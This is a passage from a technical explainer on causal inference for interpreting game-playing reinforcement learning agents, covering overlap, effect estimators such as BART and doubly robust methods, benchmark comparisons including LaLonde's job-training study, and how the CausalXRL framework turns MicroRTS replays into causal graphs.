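Ignorability usually becomes more plausible as the analyst adds covariates, but overlap becomes harder to satisfy. Suppose again that base safety is a confounder, and that early in play only agents with a safe base have a barracks. Holding base safety fixed removes the confounding, but overlap fails because no early state with an unsafe base has a barracks.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove how demanding strict overlap becomes. Take p covariates, and for each one find the absolute difference between its mean among treated units and its mean among untreated units. If half the units receive the treatment, strict overlap implies that

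average difference ≤ √(s × B / p), where B = 1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4

The quantity s measures how strongly the covariates vary together within a treatment group. It is the largest variance of any weighted sum of the covariates whose squared weights add up to 1. The analyst may use whichever group has the smaller s.

With η = 0.1, B is about 7.1. If the covariates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, then s = 1. With 20 covariates, the two groups can differ by at most 0.60 standard deviations on average across the covariates. With 6,912 covariates, the number of values in a MicroRTS state, the limit is 0.03. The groups would have to be almost identical on the average covariate, as in a randomized experiment.

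The limit shrinks only if s grows more slowly than p. If all the covariates are perfectly correlated, s equals p and the limit is 2.7 standard deviations however many there are. Soldier and building counts tend to rise together during a game, so the limit may not be very restrictive for a dozen of them. The limit applies to the whole population, so a larger sample does not loosen it. Strict overlap is a milder requirement if the treatment depends on only a few covariates, because strict overlap for those few then guarantees it for the full set.

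D'Amour and colleagues prove a simpler result that is useful for checking agents. If the propensity score always lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict the treatment from the covariates with an accuracy above 1 − η. For example, a classifier that is right more than 90 percent of the time shows that strict overlap fails for η = 0.1.

### Policies that leave nothing to chance

A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state. If the action is the treatment and the analyst holds the full state fixed, every propensity score is 0 or 1. This means there is no overlap, and playing more games with the same policy will not create any.

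Engineers who use old records to predict how a new recommendation system would perform have the same problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items and six possible orders. The old system always shows the first order, and the new one would show it 10 percent of the time. The standard method weights each record by its order's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is 0.1 for the first order and undefined for the other five, because the old system never shows them. The method effectively counts the reward from those five as zero, so it underestimates the new system.

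Many learned policies assign a probability to each action and then draw one at random, which restores overlap. If one of two actions has probability 0.95 in some state, the other has 0.05, and a large enough set of records will contain both. Ignorability also holds for the action, because the draw is random given the state. However, training often pushes these probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The best amount of randomness depends on the question. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error when nothing is known about the policy to be evaluated. According to the paper, choosing this way also makes the system take many undesirable actions and can leave the estimates very imprecise. A game agent that moved at random would rarely reach the positions that arise in good play, which are what an analyst wants to explain.

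Tanaka and colleagues use a different source of randomness, which is that people click unpredictably even when the order on the screen is fixed. Their method is unbiased if every item that might be clicked under the new system already has some chance of being clicked under the current one, and if an item's value after a click does not depend on the items around it. In a game, an unpredictable opponent could similarly cause a deterministic agent to have different numbers of barracks in otherwise similar positions.

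Without overlap, a missing arrow in a causal graph is especially hard to interpret. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) studies when a robot arm can influence an object. It proves that if the object's next position depends on the action in a given state under at least one policy, the arm can influence the object in that state. To show that the arm has no influence, the analyst needs a policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the arm always moved away from a nearby object, the analyst could not learn from the data that the arm could have pushed it.

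### Overlap in CausalXRL

Zhang and colleagues assume ignorability but do not mention overlap (also called positivity or common support) or report checking for it.

The omission matters most where the action is a feature. Zhang and colleagues' computational tests use the original state variables and the action as features. In one test, CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. A decision tree they trained as a baseline predicted the action correctly in 94.1 percent of test cases. By the result on classifiers, strict overlap for the action given the state therefore cannot hold with η above about 0.06. Explanation methods do well in such tests when the agent is predictable, but that predictability also means there is little overlap.

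CausalXRL holds every state feature fixed except the current value of whichever feature serves as the outcome. Leaving that value out can restore some variation in the action, and so improve overlap. But this variation comes from a feature that the policy responds to. If that feature also influences its own later change, it is an unadjusted confounder, and ignorability fails.

Counts of soldiers and buildings have a related problem. The number of barracks is part of the game state, so it can't vary while the whole state is held fixed. It may also be possible to infer this number from the rest of the state. Only a barracks can produce Light, Heavy and Ranged soldiers, so in a game that starts without any of these soldiers, a side that has them but no barracks must have lost one. With the number of soldiers held fixed, the analyst would be comparing players whose barracks is standing with players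 whose barracks the enemy has destroyed. Overlap may formally hold, but the two groups are in very different situations. If the features also included the total number of soldiers, the total and the counts of the other types would determine the number of Light soldiers, and overlap would fail completely.

The choice of treatment values can also lead to comparisons between values that never occur. CausalXRL rescales numerical features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and by default it compares the values 1 and 0. Suppose the agent has no barracks in 30 percent of states, one in 60 percent and two in 10 percent. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, so the default comparison is between 1.4 barracks and 0.8, neither of which ever occurs. A tree with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 treats both values as one barracks and finds no effect, while a tree with a threshold at 0.9 compares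 one barracks with none. The data give no reason to prefer 0.5 or 0.9, since both thresholds divide the observed states in the same way. Comparing one barracks with none, or two with one, would avoid this problem.

### Finding the gaps

The usual check is to estimate every unit's propensity score and draw separate histograms for treated and untreated units. In the altered barracks example, both histograms have a bar at 0.2, but only the one for states with a barracks has a bar at 1.

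With many covariates, the scores come from a model and depend on its settings. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to their sample with the missing group. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimated scores were close to those from a standard regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could give the untreated option a probability of zero. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, offer a formal assessment that assumes only that the units are independent draws from one population, an assumption that successive states from one game violate.

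A histogram of scores can also show a lack of overlap that doesn't matter. Hill and Su note that overlap is necessary only for a set of covariates sufficient for ignorability. If a covariate determines whether the agent builds but has no bearing on the outcome, the analyst can often leave it out. Hill and Su instead check overlap using BART's uncertainty about each unit's unobserved outcome. One version discards a unit if this uncertainty exceeds, by a set margin, the largest uncertainty about any observed outcome in its treatment group. This rule can miss gaps if BART understates uncertainty outside the data.

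### Changing the question

Trimming removes units with extreme propensity scores. A common rule of thumb, which *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) repeats, keeps those with scores from 0.1 to 0.9. In the altered example, this removes every late state, so the estimated effect of 0.20 applies only to early play. Trimming can also remove much of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of units with scores between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. With the 94.1 percent accuracy in CartPole, at most 59 percent of the test states could pass the 0.1 to 0.9 rule. Trimming may also leave no estimate for the particular state someone wants explained, as *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) points out.

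Overlap weights avoid a cut-off by giving each unit a weight proportional to e(L) × (1 − e(L)), which is greatest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If late states had a score of 0.99 instead of 1, each would have a weight of 0.0099, compared with 0.16 for an early state. Late states would then make up half the data but only 6 percent of the total weight. The result mainly describes the effect in states where the agent might plausibly have made either choice. Hill and Su object that those may not be the units anyone cares about, and an analyst studying an agent may be most interested in the states where it always makes the same choice.

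An analyst can also estimate the effect of a smaller change to the treatment, such as doubling the odds of having a barracks in every state. The probability of having one would rise from 0.2 to 0.33 in early play and stay at 1 in late play. The chance of gaining a Ranged soldier would rise by about 0.027 in early play and 0.013 overall. This calculation doesn't use the empty row, but it also doesn't show what a barracks does in late play.

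Bounds answer the original question with a range instead of a single number. Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat scores close to 0 or 1 as gaps, so that the result doesn't have to depend on a handful of unusual states. If the gap is small, the interval can still establish the direction of an effect. For example, if late states made up 30 percent of the total instead of half, the overall effect would lie between 0.05 and 0.35, so a barracks would help on average. The calculation still requires ignorability where overlap holds, as well as limits on the outcome. These limits are obvious for a yes-or-no outcome, but for the change in a soldier count, the analyst has to find them in the rules of the game, and wide limits give wide bounds.

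## How are the effects estimated, and how close do they come to the truth?

The adjustment formula requires the average outcome for each combination of treatment and covariates. With many covariates, most combinations occur once or never in the data, so the analyst needs a method that also uses data from similar combinations.

The resulting estimate can then miss the true effect for two separate reasons:

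estimate − true effect = (estimate − adjusted difference) + (adjusted difference − true effect)

The adjusted difference is what the adjustment formula would give with unlimited data. The first bracket is estimation error, which better methods and more data reduce. The second bracket is zero if consistency, SUTVA and ignorability hold. If they fail, more data will not remove it. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call the adjusted difference a statistical estimand and the true effect a causal one. They stress that a method can estimate the adjusted difference very well and still be far from the true effect.

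### Regression, matching and weighting

In outcome regression, the analyst fits a function f(a, x) that predicts the outcome from the treatment a and the covariates x. The analyst then predicts every unit's outcome with and without the treatment and averages the differences:

ATE estimate = (1/n) Σ [f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ)]

In the original barracks example with 200 states, let x be 1 for late states and 0 for early ones. This function reproduces all four shares:

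f(a, x) = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.4x

The estimate is therefore 0.20. If the analyst leaves out x, the best fit becomes 0.18 + 0.44a, and the estimate is again the raw difference of 0.44. Regression works only if f has the right form, including any interactions. If a barracks helped much more in late play, this function would still give the same effect for both stages. Imbens and Xu report that regression is still the most common approach among applied researchers, who usually assume a linear function and a constant effect.

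Matching does without a formula for the outcome. For each treated unit, the analyst finds the untreated unit with the closest covariates and compares the two outcomes:

Average effect on the treated = (1/n₁) Σ (Yᵢ − Y′ᵢ)

Here the sum runs over the n₁ treated units, and Y′ᵢ is the outcome of unit i's match. In the example, the analyst pairs each state that has a barracks with one from the same stage that does not. There are 80 late states with a barracks and only 20 without, so each of those 20 is used four times. The matches gained a Ranged soldier in 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 of cases, compared with 0.62 for the states with a barracks, so the difference is again 0.20.

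When units are matched on many covariates, even the closest match may be quite different, and Imbens and Xu warn that this can cause large biases. Analysts often match on the propensity score instead, or use regression to correct for the differences that remain within pairs.

Inverse-probability weighting uses only the propensity score. Each unit gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment it actually received, which is 1/e(x) for treated units and 1/(1 − e(x)) for the others. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that divides by the total weight in each group:

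E[Y(1)] estimate = Σ (Aᵢ Yᵢ / e(xᵢ)) ÷ Σ (Aᵢ / e(xᵢ))

E[Y(0)] estimate = Σ ((1 − Aᵢ) Yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ))) ÷ Σ ((1 − Aᵢ) / (1 − e(xᵢ)))

Only a fifth of early states have a barracks, so each of them has to stand for five.

| Stage | Barracks? | States | Weight | Weighted states | Weighted gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | yes | 20 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Early | no | 80 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 10 |
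| Late | yes | 80 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 70 |
| Late | no | 20 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 50 |

The weighted mean is (30 + 70) / 200 = 0.5 with a barracks and (10 + 50) / 200 = 0.3 without, so the estimated effect is again 0.20. After weighting, each group contains as many early states as late ones, so the stage of play no longer distorts the comparison.

Weighting requires correct propensity scores but no model of the outcome. It becomes unreliable when scores are close to 0 or 1, since a treated unit with a score of 0.01 counts as 100 units.

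### Combining two models

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and adds a weighted average of the model's errors:

E[Y(1)] estimate = (1/n) Σ [f(1, xᵢ) + Aᵢ (Yᵢ − f(1, xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)]

The estimate of E[Y(0)] has the same form, with f(0, x), 1 − A and 1 − e(x). Suppose the analyst's outcome model wrongly ignores the stage of play, so it predicts a chance of 0.62 for every state with a barracks. For the 20 early states it predicts 12.4 gains when there were 6, an error of −6.4, or −32 after multiplying by the weight of 5. For the 80 late states it predicts 49.6 gains when there were 56, an error of 6.4, or 8 after multiplying by the weight of 1.25. The total correction is −24 / 200 = −0.12, which lowers the estimate from 0.62 to 0.50. The same calculation raises the other mean from 0.18 to 0.30. Both estimates are now right because the scores are correct, even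 though the outcome model is wrong.

The estimates are also 0.50 and 0.30 if the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every score to 0.5. The outcome model's errors then average zero within each row of the table, so the wrong weights don't change the estimates. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.44 again.

Bannon and colleagues give the general formula for the bias in the first mean, where e and f are the analyst's models:

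bias = E[ (A − e(x)) / e(x) × (Y(1) − f(1, x)) ]

The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If the outcome model is too low by 0.1 everywhere and the true propensity score is always 10 percent above the estimated one, the bias is only 0.01. The approach therefore suits machine learning methods, whose fits are flexible but usually slightly wrong. Double machine learning, for example, uses them for both models. Imbens and Xu say that methodologists now generally favour such combined estimators over regression or weighting alone.

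The formula assumes ignorability, so double robustness does not protect against a hidden confounder. For example, if base safety is not among the covariates, both the outcome model and the propensity model omit it.

### BART

CausalXRL estimates its effects with BART, which is a form of outcome regression. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, model the outcome as a sum of m small decision trees plus random noise:

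Y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₘ(x) + ε

The model uses 200 trees by default. One tree might add 0.2 Light soldiers to the prediction if the agent has more than three workers and subtract 0.1 otherwise. The full prediction for a state is the sum of the 200 trees' values for that state.

So many trees could easily fit the noise in the data. BART limits this with priors, which are probability distributions over possible trees before any data come in. One prior keeps the trees small. A node that lies d levels below the top of its tree splits with probability

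0.95 / (1 + d)²

The top node therefore splits with probability 0.95, and each of its two branches splits again with probability about 0.24. Under this prior, 55 percent of trees have two endpoints, 28 percent have three, and 3 percent have five or more.

Another prior keeps the values at the endpoints close to zero. BART rescales the outcome to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and gives each endpoint value a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

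0.5 / (2√m)

With 200 trees, this is about 0.018. If the number of Light soldiers in the data ranges from 0 to 10, a single tree will typically shift the prediction by less than 0.2 soldiers. The 200 trees together can still reach any value in the range, because their sum has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 2.5 soldiers. The data can also override the priors. When Chipman and colleagues allowed only one tree in a simulated example, it often grew to 17 endpoints.

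Many different sets of trees fit the same data about equally well, so BART draws a sample of them instead of searching for the best one. The algorithm begins with 200 trees that have no splits. It takes the first tree, subtracts the predictions of the other 199 from the outcomes, and proposes a random change to the tree. The change may add a split, remove one, alter a splitting rule, or swap the rules of two connected nodes. The algorithm accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the priors and on how well the tree fits what is left of the outcomes, then draws new values for the tree's endpoints. After doing the same for each of the other trees, it draws a new value for the amount of noise, which completes one round and produces one plausible fit. Chipman and colleagues typically discarded the first 200 rounds and kept the next 1,000.

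The statistician Jennifer Hill brought BART to causal inference in 2011. Under strong ignorability, estimating an effect reduces to predicting the outcome with and without treatment, and Hill proposed using BART because it predicts so well. The treatment goes in as one more input. For each saved fit k, the analyst computes

τₖ(x) = fₖ(1, x) − fₖ(0, x)

With 1,000 saved fits, this gives 1,000 values for the effect at x. Their mean is the estimated CATE, and the middle 95 percent form an interval. If the values for some state average 1.4 Light soldiers, with 25 of them below 0.3 and 25 above 2.6, the estimate is 1.4 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.6. To get an ATE with its own interval, the analyst averages the effects over all states within each fit, then takes the mean and interval of the 1,000 averages. For a yes-or-no outcome, BART converts the sum of the trees into a probability, so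 the effects are differences in probability.

Only trees that split on the treatment contribute to τₖ(x). A tree that splits on the barracks alone adds the same amount to the effect in every state, while one that splits on the barracks and then on workers makes the effect depend on workers. The analyst doesn't have to specify such interactions in advance, which helps a lot when nobody knows how an agent plays. But the interval covers only uncertainty about f, so a missing confounder does not widen it.

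### When regularization biases the effect

Regularization, the use of priors or penalties that favour simple fits, usually improves predictions. But Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) show in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* that it can bias effect estimates, even when the data include every confounder.

In their main example, 250 patients each have two blood pressure readings, and the outcome is a measure of heart distress. Distress jumps when the first reading exceeds the second (in standardized units), and doctors give the drug mostly to patients above that threshold. On a plot of the two readings, the threshold is a diagonal line. A tree splits on one reading at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the diagonal, and BART's priors make that many splits improbable. A single split on the drug reproduces much of the same pattern, because most patients on one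 side of the line took the drug and most on the other side did not. The fitted model therefore attributes part of the effect of blood pressure to the drug. Over 200 simulated data sets, BART's bias was 0.27 for a true effect of size 1, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 65 percent of the time.

Hahn and colleagues expect this problem when people choose the treatment based on how they think a unit would do without it, as when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. A trained agent could do something similar if it builds a barracks mainly when it is already winning.

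To fix this, they estimate the propensity score first and give it to BART as an additional covariate. A single split on the score can then represent the diagonal, so a split on the drug is no longer the simplest way to fit the pattern. In the example, the bias fell to 0.14 and the intervals contained the true effect 95 percent of the time.

They also propose the Bayesian causal forest, which gives the effect its own set of trees:

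f(a, x) = μ(x, ê(x)) + τ(x) × a

Here ê(x) is the estimated propensity score, μ describes the outcome without treatment, and τ is the effect. By default, μ has 200 trees and τ has 50. Under the prior, three quarters of the trees for τ have no splits, so the model stays close to a constant effect unless the data support a more complicated one. In ordinary BART, the prior on the effect is a by-product of other settings and changes with the number of covariates.

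Other flexible methods include causal forests and meta-learners. A causal forest also averages many trees, but it chooses splits that separate units with different effects rather than different outcomes. Meta-learners turn any prediction method into an effect estimator. The S-learner fits one model with the treatment as an input, as Hill did, and the T-learner fits one model to the treated units and another to the rest. Hahn and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated data with a constant effect of 3, a nonlinear outcome and 250 units.

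| Method | Root mean squared error of the ATE | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.26 | 94.5% |
| BART with the propensity score | 0.54 | 78% |
| Causal forest | 0.81 | 42.5% |
| BART | 0.84 | 42.5% |
| Separate BART models for treated and untreated | 1.48 | 3.5% |
| Linear regression with interactions | 1.77 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian causal forest is designed to handle strong selection like that in these simulations, so the results probably overstate its general accuracy. BART's error fell to 0.31 with 500 units. Linear regression did best when the true relationship was linear.

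An analyst can't detect this bias by checking how well a model predicts. Hahn and colleagues fitted both BART and a Bayesian causal forest to survey data on smoking and medical spending for 6,798 people. The two models' predictions of spending correlated at 0.98, but their estimates of heavy smoking's effect on each person's spending correlated at only 0.70. Two models could likewise predict an agent's games almost equally well and still disagree about the effect of its barracks.

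### Tests with ignorability built in

Statisticians who propose a method usually test it against a few rivals on data they chose themselves. To get a fairer comparison, Dorie, Hill and colleagues ran a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, reported in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017). They created the data, and other researchers submitted 30 methods. This separation matters because Hill, one of the organisers, had proposed BART for causal inference.

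The organisers took 58 real covariates for 4,802 cases from a large study of pregnancies, as if to study how birth weight affects a child's IQ. They then simulated the treatment and the outcome, so they knew the true effect. They designed 77 settings, which differed in features such as how nonlinear the outcome was, how many units received the treatment and how much the effect varied, and generated 100 data sets for each, or 7,700 in all. In every data set, ignorability held and every treated unit had comparable untreated units, so any error came from the estimation.

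The automated methods ran on all 7,700 data sets, and most estimated the average effect on the treated well. Their bias and root mean squared error were at most about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with a median true effect of 0.68. BART was among the four best automated submissions. The most successful methods all modelled the outcome flexibly, and modelling only the treatment flexibly helped less. Beyond that, the organisers could hardly predict from a data set's characteristics how well a given method would do on it.

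BART's 95 percent intervals were less accurate, containing the true effect about 82 percent of the time. Adding the propensity score raised this to just over 90 percent. Adding a correction related to the doubly robust estimator brought it close to 95 percent but made the intervals about 50 percent longer. The organisers also got slightly better estimates by running BART's sampling algorithm several times from different starting points, whereas Chipman and colleagues had relied on one long run. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), which uses the competition to test analyses written by language models, says that multiple runs are now recognised as best practice.

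Effects on individual units are much harder to estimate than average effects. Hahn and colleagues later reran BART on the competition data. Its average absolute error was 0.012 for the average effect on the treated, but its root mean squared error for individual effects averaged 0.36. The Bayesian causal forest reduced these errors only to 0.008 and 0.33. An estimate of what a barracks does in one particular state is therefore likely to be far less precise than an estimate of its average effect over many states.

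The competition used only data sets with independent units, a treatment with two values and a continuous outcome, so it also left out some difficulties that arise with recorded games.

### LaLonde's job-training comparison

Simulations can't show how often ignorability holds in practice. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde investigated this with real data. The National Supported Work programme had given up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and had chosen participants by lottery. LaLonde kept the trained participants but replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys. If the usual statistical adjustments worked, they should have recovered the experimental result.

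The table below gives the estimated effects on men's annual earnings in 1978. The last column adjusts for age, education, race, marital status, and earnings and employment in 1975.

| Comparison group | Raw difference | Difference after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized controls | $886 | $662 |
| Current Population Survey | −$8,870 | −$805 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,578 | −$1,228 |

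Training raised earnings in the experiment but appeared to lower them when the men in either survey were used for comparison. The men in the surveys had earned far more to begin with, averaging about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the programme. Regression removed most of the gap, but the estimated effect was still negative. LaLonde also found that the estimates varied widely between models and that tests of model fit were little help in choosing between them.

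In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of men whose 1974 earnings were also known and compared participants only with survey members who had similar propensity scores. Their estimates came close to the subset's experimental benchmark of $1,794.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same subset with ten modern methods, including regression, matching, weighting and doubly robust machine learning. With the Current Population Survey as the comparison group, the raw difference in the untrimmed data was −$8,497. After adjustment, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. When the data were trimmed to improve overlap, the estimates were closer together and centred on the new benchmark of $1,911.

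Estimates from the other survey ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming, they agreed much more closely, but all were negative, while the experimental benchmark was $306. Trimming left samples so small that chance could explain the gap. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974, most modern methods again gave estimates that were close to one another but differed from the experimental result.

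Agreement between methods therefore suggests that estimation error is small, but it doesn't test ignorability. Imbens and Xu examined ignorability with a placebo test, using earnings in 1975, before the training began, as the outcome. All the methods produced large negative "effects" with both surveys, even after trimming. The close match with the first survey may therefore have been partly luck. The placebo test doesn't prove that the main analysis was biased, because it had to leave 1975 earnings out of the covariates, and the main analysis includes them. Without the experiment, nobody could have known which survey's estimates to trust.

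The estimates of individual effects were worse, as in the competition. In the experimental data, the estimated CATEs ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the Current Population Survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the average was about right. More than a quarter of the participants appeared to have lost money through training. Trimming narrowed the range and made the two sets of CATEs roughly similar.

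Nonexperimental data can pass such checks. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts that measured how winnings affected later work. The survey recorded earnings for six years before the win, and the placebo tests found no sign of bias. The treatment here was already close to random, and the earlier earnings probably captured most of the differences between the winners of large prizes and the others.

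Comparisons like LaLonde's don't show why a method misses the experimental result. Dorie and colleagues point out that the cause could be either a hidden confounder or a poor model. Each comparison also covers only one real situation.

### Advertising experiments

Online advertising offers many more comparisons and far richer data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook. They tried to recover the experimental results without the randomized control groups, using more than 5,000 features of each user. They applied double machine learning with deep neural networks and, separately, a form of propensity score matching.

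Double machine learning and matching both produced median estimates far above the median effects measured in the experiments. For outcomes near the point of purchase, the median experimental effect was an increase of 5 percent, but the median estimate was 24 percent with double machine learning and 64 percent with matching. For early outcomes, such as viewing a page, the experimental median was 29 percent, compared with 83 percent for double machine learning and 173 percent for matching.

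With samples this large, estimation error is unlikely to explain such gaps. More plausibly, Facebook's advertising system selects users in ways that even 5,000 features do not capture, and the selected users were already more likely to buy. Counts of soldiers and buildings are incomplete in the same way, but a game program stores everything the policy can respond to, so an analyst could in principle add the missing information.

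### Pretrained estimators

Since 2025, some researchers have trained neural networks to estimate effects from a table of data. The network learns from a great many simulated data sets whose true effects are known. Given a new table of covariates, treatments and outcomes, it produces estimates in one step, so the analyst doesn't have to choose or fit a model. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *Do-PFN* (Robertson and colleagues, 2025) are two examples.

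These networks' causal assumptions come from the simulated data used to train them. CausalPFN learns only from simulations in which ignorability holds, so its estimates are reliable only for data in which ignorability also holds. Do-PFN learns from simulations with many different causal structures, and the user does not have to supply a graph. However, its only input about the case at hand is still the data table, which may not show whether ignorability holds. The 200 barracks records, for example, fit both a real effect and a hidden confounder. A network given those records must return the same answer in both cases, and that answer depends on how common each kind of process was in its training simulations.

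## How was the framework used to explain game-playing agents, and what was found?

All the estimators so far need someone to choose a treatment and an outcome. An analyst who doesn't know how an agent plays may not know which pairs to choose, so CausalXRL estimates the effect of every feature on every other. Zhang and colleagues compute these effects from a table of features taken from replayed games, then draw the effects as arrows in a graph.

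### From replayed games to a table

In the MicroRTS experiments, the trained agent (blue) plays against CoacAI (red), a hand-written program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe the agent behind one of their graphs as a "gridnet PPO agent". PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and Gridnet is a design in which the network picks an action for every square of the map at once.

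In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues trained agents of this type on a single computer. The agents received 10 points for a win, 4 for each soldier produced, and smaller amounts for workers, buildings, harvesting and attacks, so three soldiers earned more than a win. Gridnet agents collected more of this reward than agents with another design, partly by building more barracks and soldiers, but they won and lost about as often. An agent trained with such a reward may build soldiers whatever its opponent does, even if a graph of its play seems to show it responding to the enemy.

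Of the three kinds of soldier, a Heavy one does 4 points of damage per attack, a Light one 2 and a Ranged one 1. Light and Heavy soldiers can absorb 4 points but have to stand next to their target, while a Ranged soldier dies after 1 point but can attack from a distance. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough cycle in which Light soldiers are fast enough to catch Ranged ones, Ranged soldiers can stay out of reach of the slow Heavy ones, and Heavy soldiers beat Light ones.

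The features are counts of each type for each side, such as blue workers or red barracks, plus elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues also set out a procedure for agreeing on features. Experts first watch a sample of replays separately and propose features, with a definition and a reason for each. They then argue over the conflicting proposals while looking at the same moments of play, so that one expert with a good counterexample can change the list. Finally they vote, and each feature gets a score:

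Score = Σ (confidence × vote) ÷ Σ confidence

A vote to accept counts as 1 and a vote to reject counts as 0. If two experts accept a feature with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and a third rejects it with confidence 0.5, the score is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Features that score above a preset threshold go on the list. The experts should keep only features that they can define clearly, that a program can extract from the replays, that no simpler feature already covers, and that plausibly matter to behaviour or outcomes. This procedure could produce richer features, such as how much pressure a base is under, but the published MicroRTS graphs use counts.

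A program then replays the games and stores a new record whenever a feature changes. Part of the table might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Step | Blue workers | Blue barracks | Blue Ranged | Red Heavy | Next change in blue Ranged | Next change in red Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 340 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 372 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

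The last row is there because the agent gains a worker at step 390, which ends the interval even though neither soldier count changes.

Storing only the changes keeps the table small, but it can make one feature appear to affect another when it does not. Suppose that in each ten-step interval the agent gains a worker with probability 0.1, whether or not it has a barracks. If it has a barracks, it also gains a soldier with probability 0.3, independently of the workers, and nothing else changes. Without a barracks, every record is of a new worker. With a barracks, something changes in 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37 percent of the intervals, so only 0.1 / 0.37 = 27 percent of the records include a new worker. The barracks then appears to lower the number of workers gained per record from 1 to 0.27, although it has no effect on workers. Storing a record at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed,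 would avoid this distortion.

### Every pair in turn

For each ordered pair of features j and i, the treatment is the value of feature j in one record, and the outcome is the change in feature i before the next record:

Δᵢ = (feature i in the next record) − (feature i in this record)

The covariates x are all the features except i and j. A BART model, the sum of small decision trees described earlier, learns to predict the change:

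Δᵢ = f(feature j, x) + noise

As before, the estimated CATE is the model's prediction for a treatment value of 1 minus its prediction for a value of 0. These values are standardized, so the default estimate compares one standard deviation above feature j's average with the average.

Suppose the treatment is the number of blue barracks and the outcome is the next change in the number of blue Ranged soldiers. A CATE of 0.2 means that, with the other features held fixed, the higher number of barracks adds 0.2 to the expected change. A separate model is needed to estimate the effect of the number of Ranged soldiers on the next change in the number of barracks. The 14 features form 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, each with its own model.

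The outcome covers only the time until the next record. A barracks needs many steps to produce a soldier, and in a busy game several other counts may change first, so the effect of the barracks may be spread over several records, with little of it in each. If a barracks helps only much later, for instance by forcing the enemy to defend, its effect may not appear in any of these records.

### When does a pair get an arrow?

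CausalXRL draws an arrow from j to i if the central 95 percent of the "CATE samples" lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Zhang and colleagues do not make clear what a sample is. Their algorithm computes an effect for each record, which suggests one sample per state. The percentiles would then describe how the effect varies between states. But in their analysis of different thresholds, they describe the samples as draws from BART, which are the many plausible fits it produces for the same data. In that case, the percentiles would describe how uncertain the estimate is.

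The choice can decide whether an arrow appears. Suppose an extra barracks adds 0.3 to the next change in Light soldiers in 95 percent of states and nothing in the other 5 percent, where the agent has no resources to spend. Suppose also that there are enough games to estimate these effects almost exactly. If the percentiles run across states, the 2.5th percentile is 0 and there is no arrow, but if they describe uncertainty about the average effect, which is 0.285, there is an arrow because both percentiles are close to that average.

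Conversely, if the estimated effect is 0.05 in every state with a margin of error of 0.2, the percentiles across states produce an arrow but the percentiles for uncertainty do not. More games would narrow the percentiles for uncertainty, so with enough data even a tiny effect would get an arrow. The percentiles across states would still reflect real differences between states, however many games there were.

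Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as statistically conservative, but they do not mention any correction for the number of pairs. If no feature affected any other, and the interval for each pair wrongly excluded zero 5 percent of the time, the 182 tests would produce about nine false arrows. In the 2016 competition, BART's nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true average effect only about 82 percent of the time. If the intervals here missed equally often, the tests would produce about 33 false arrows.

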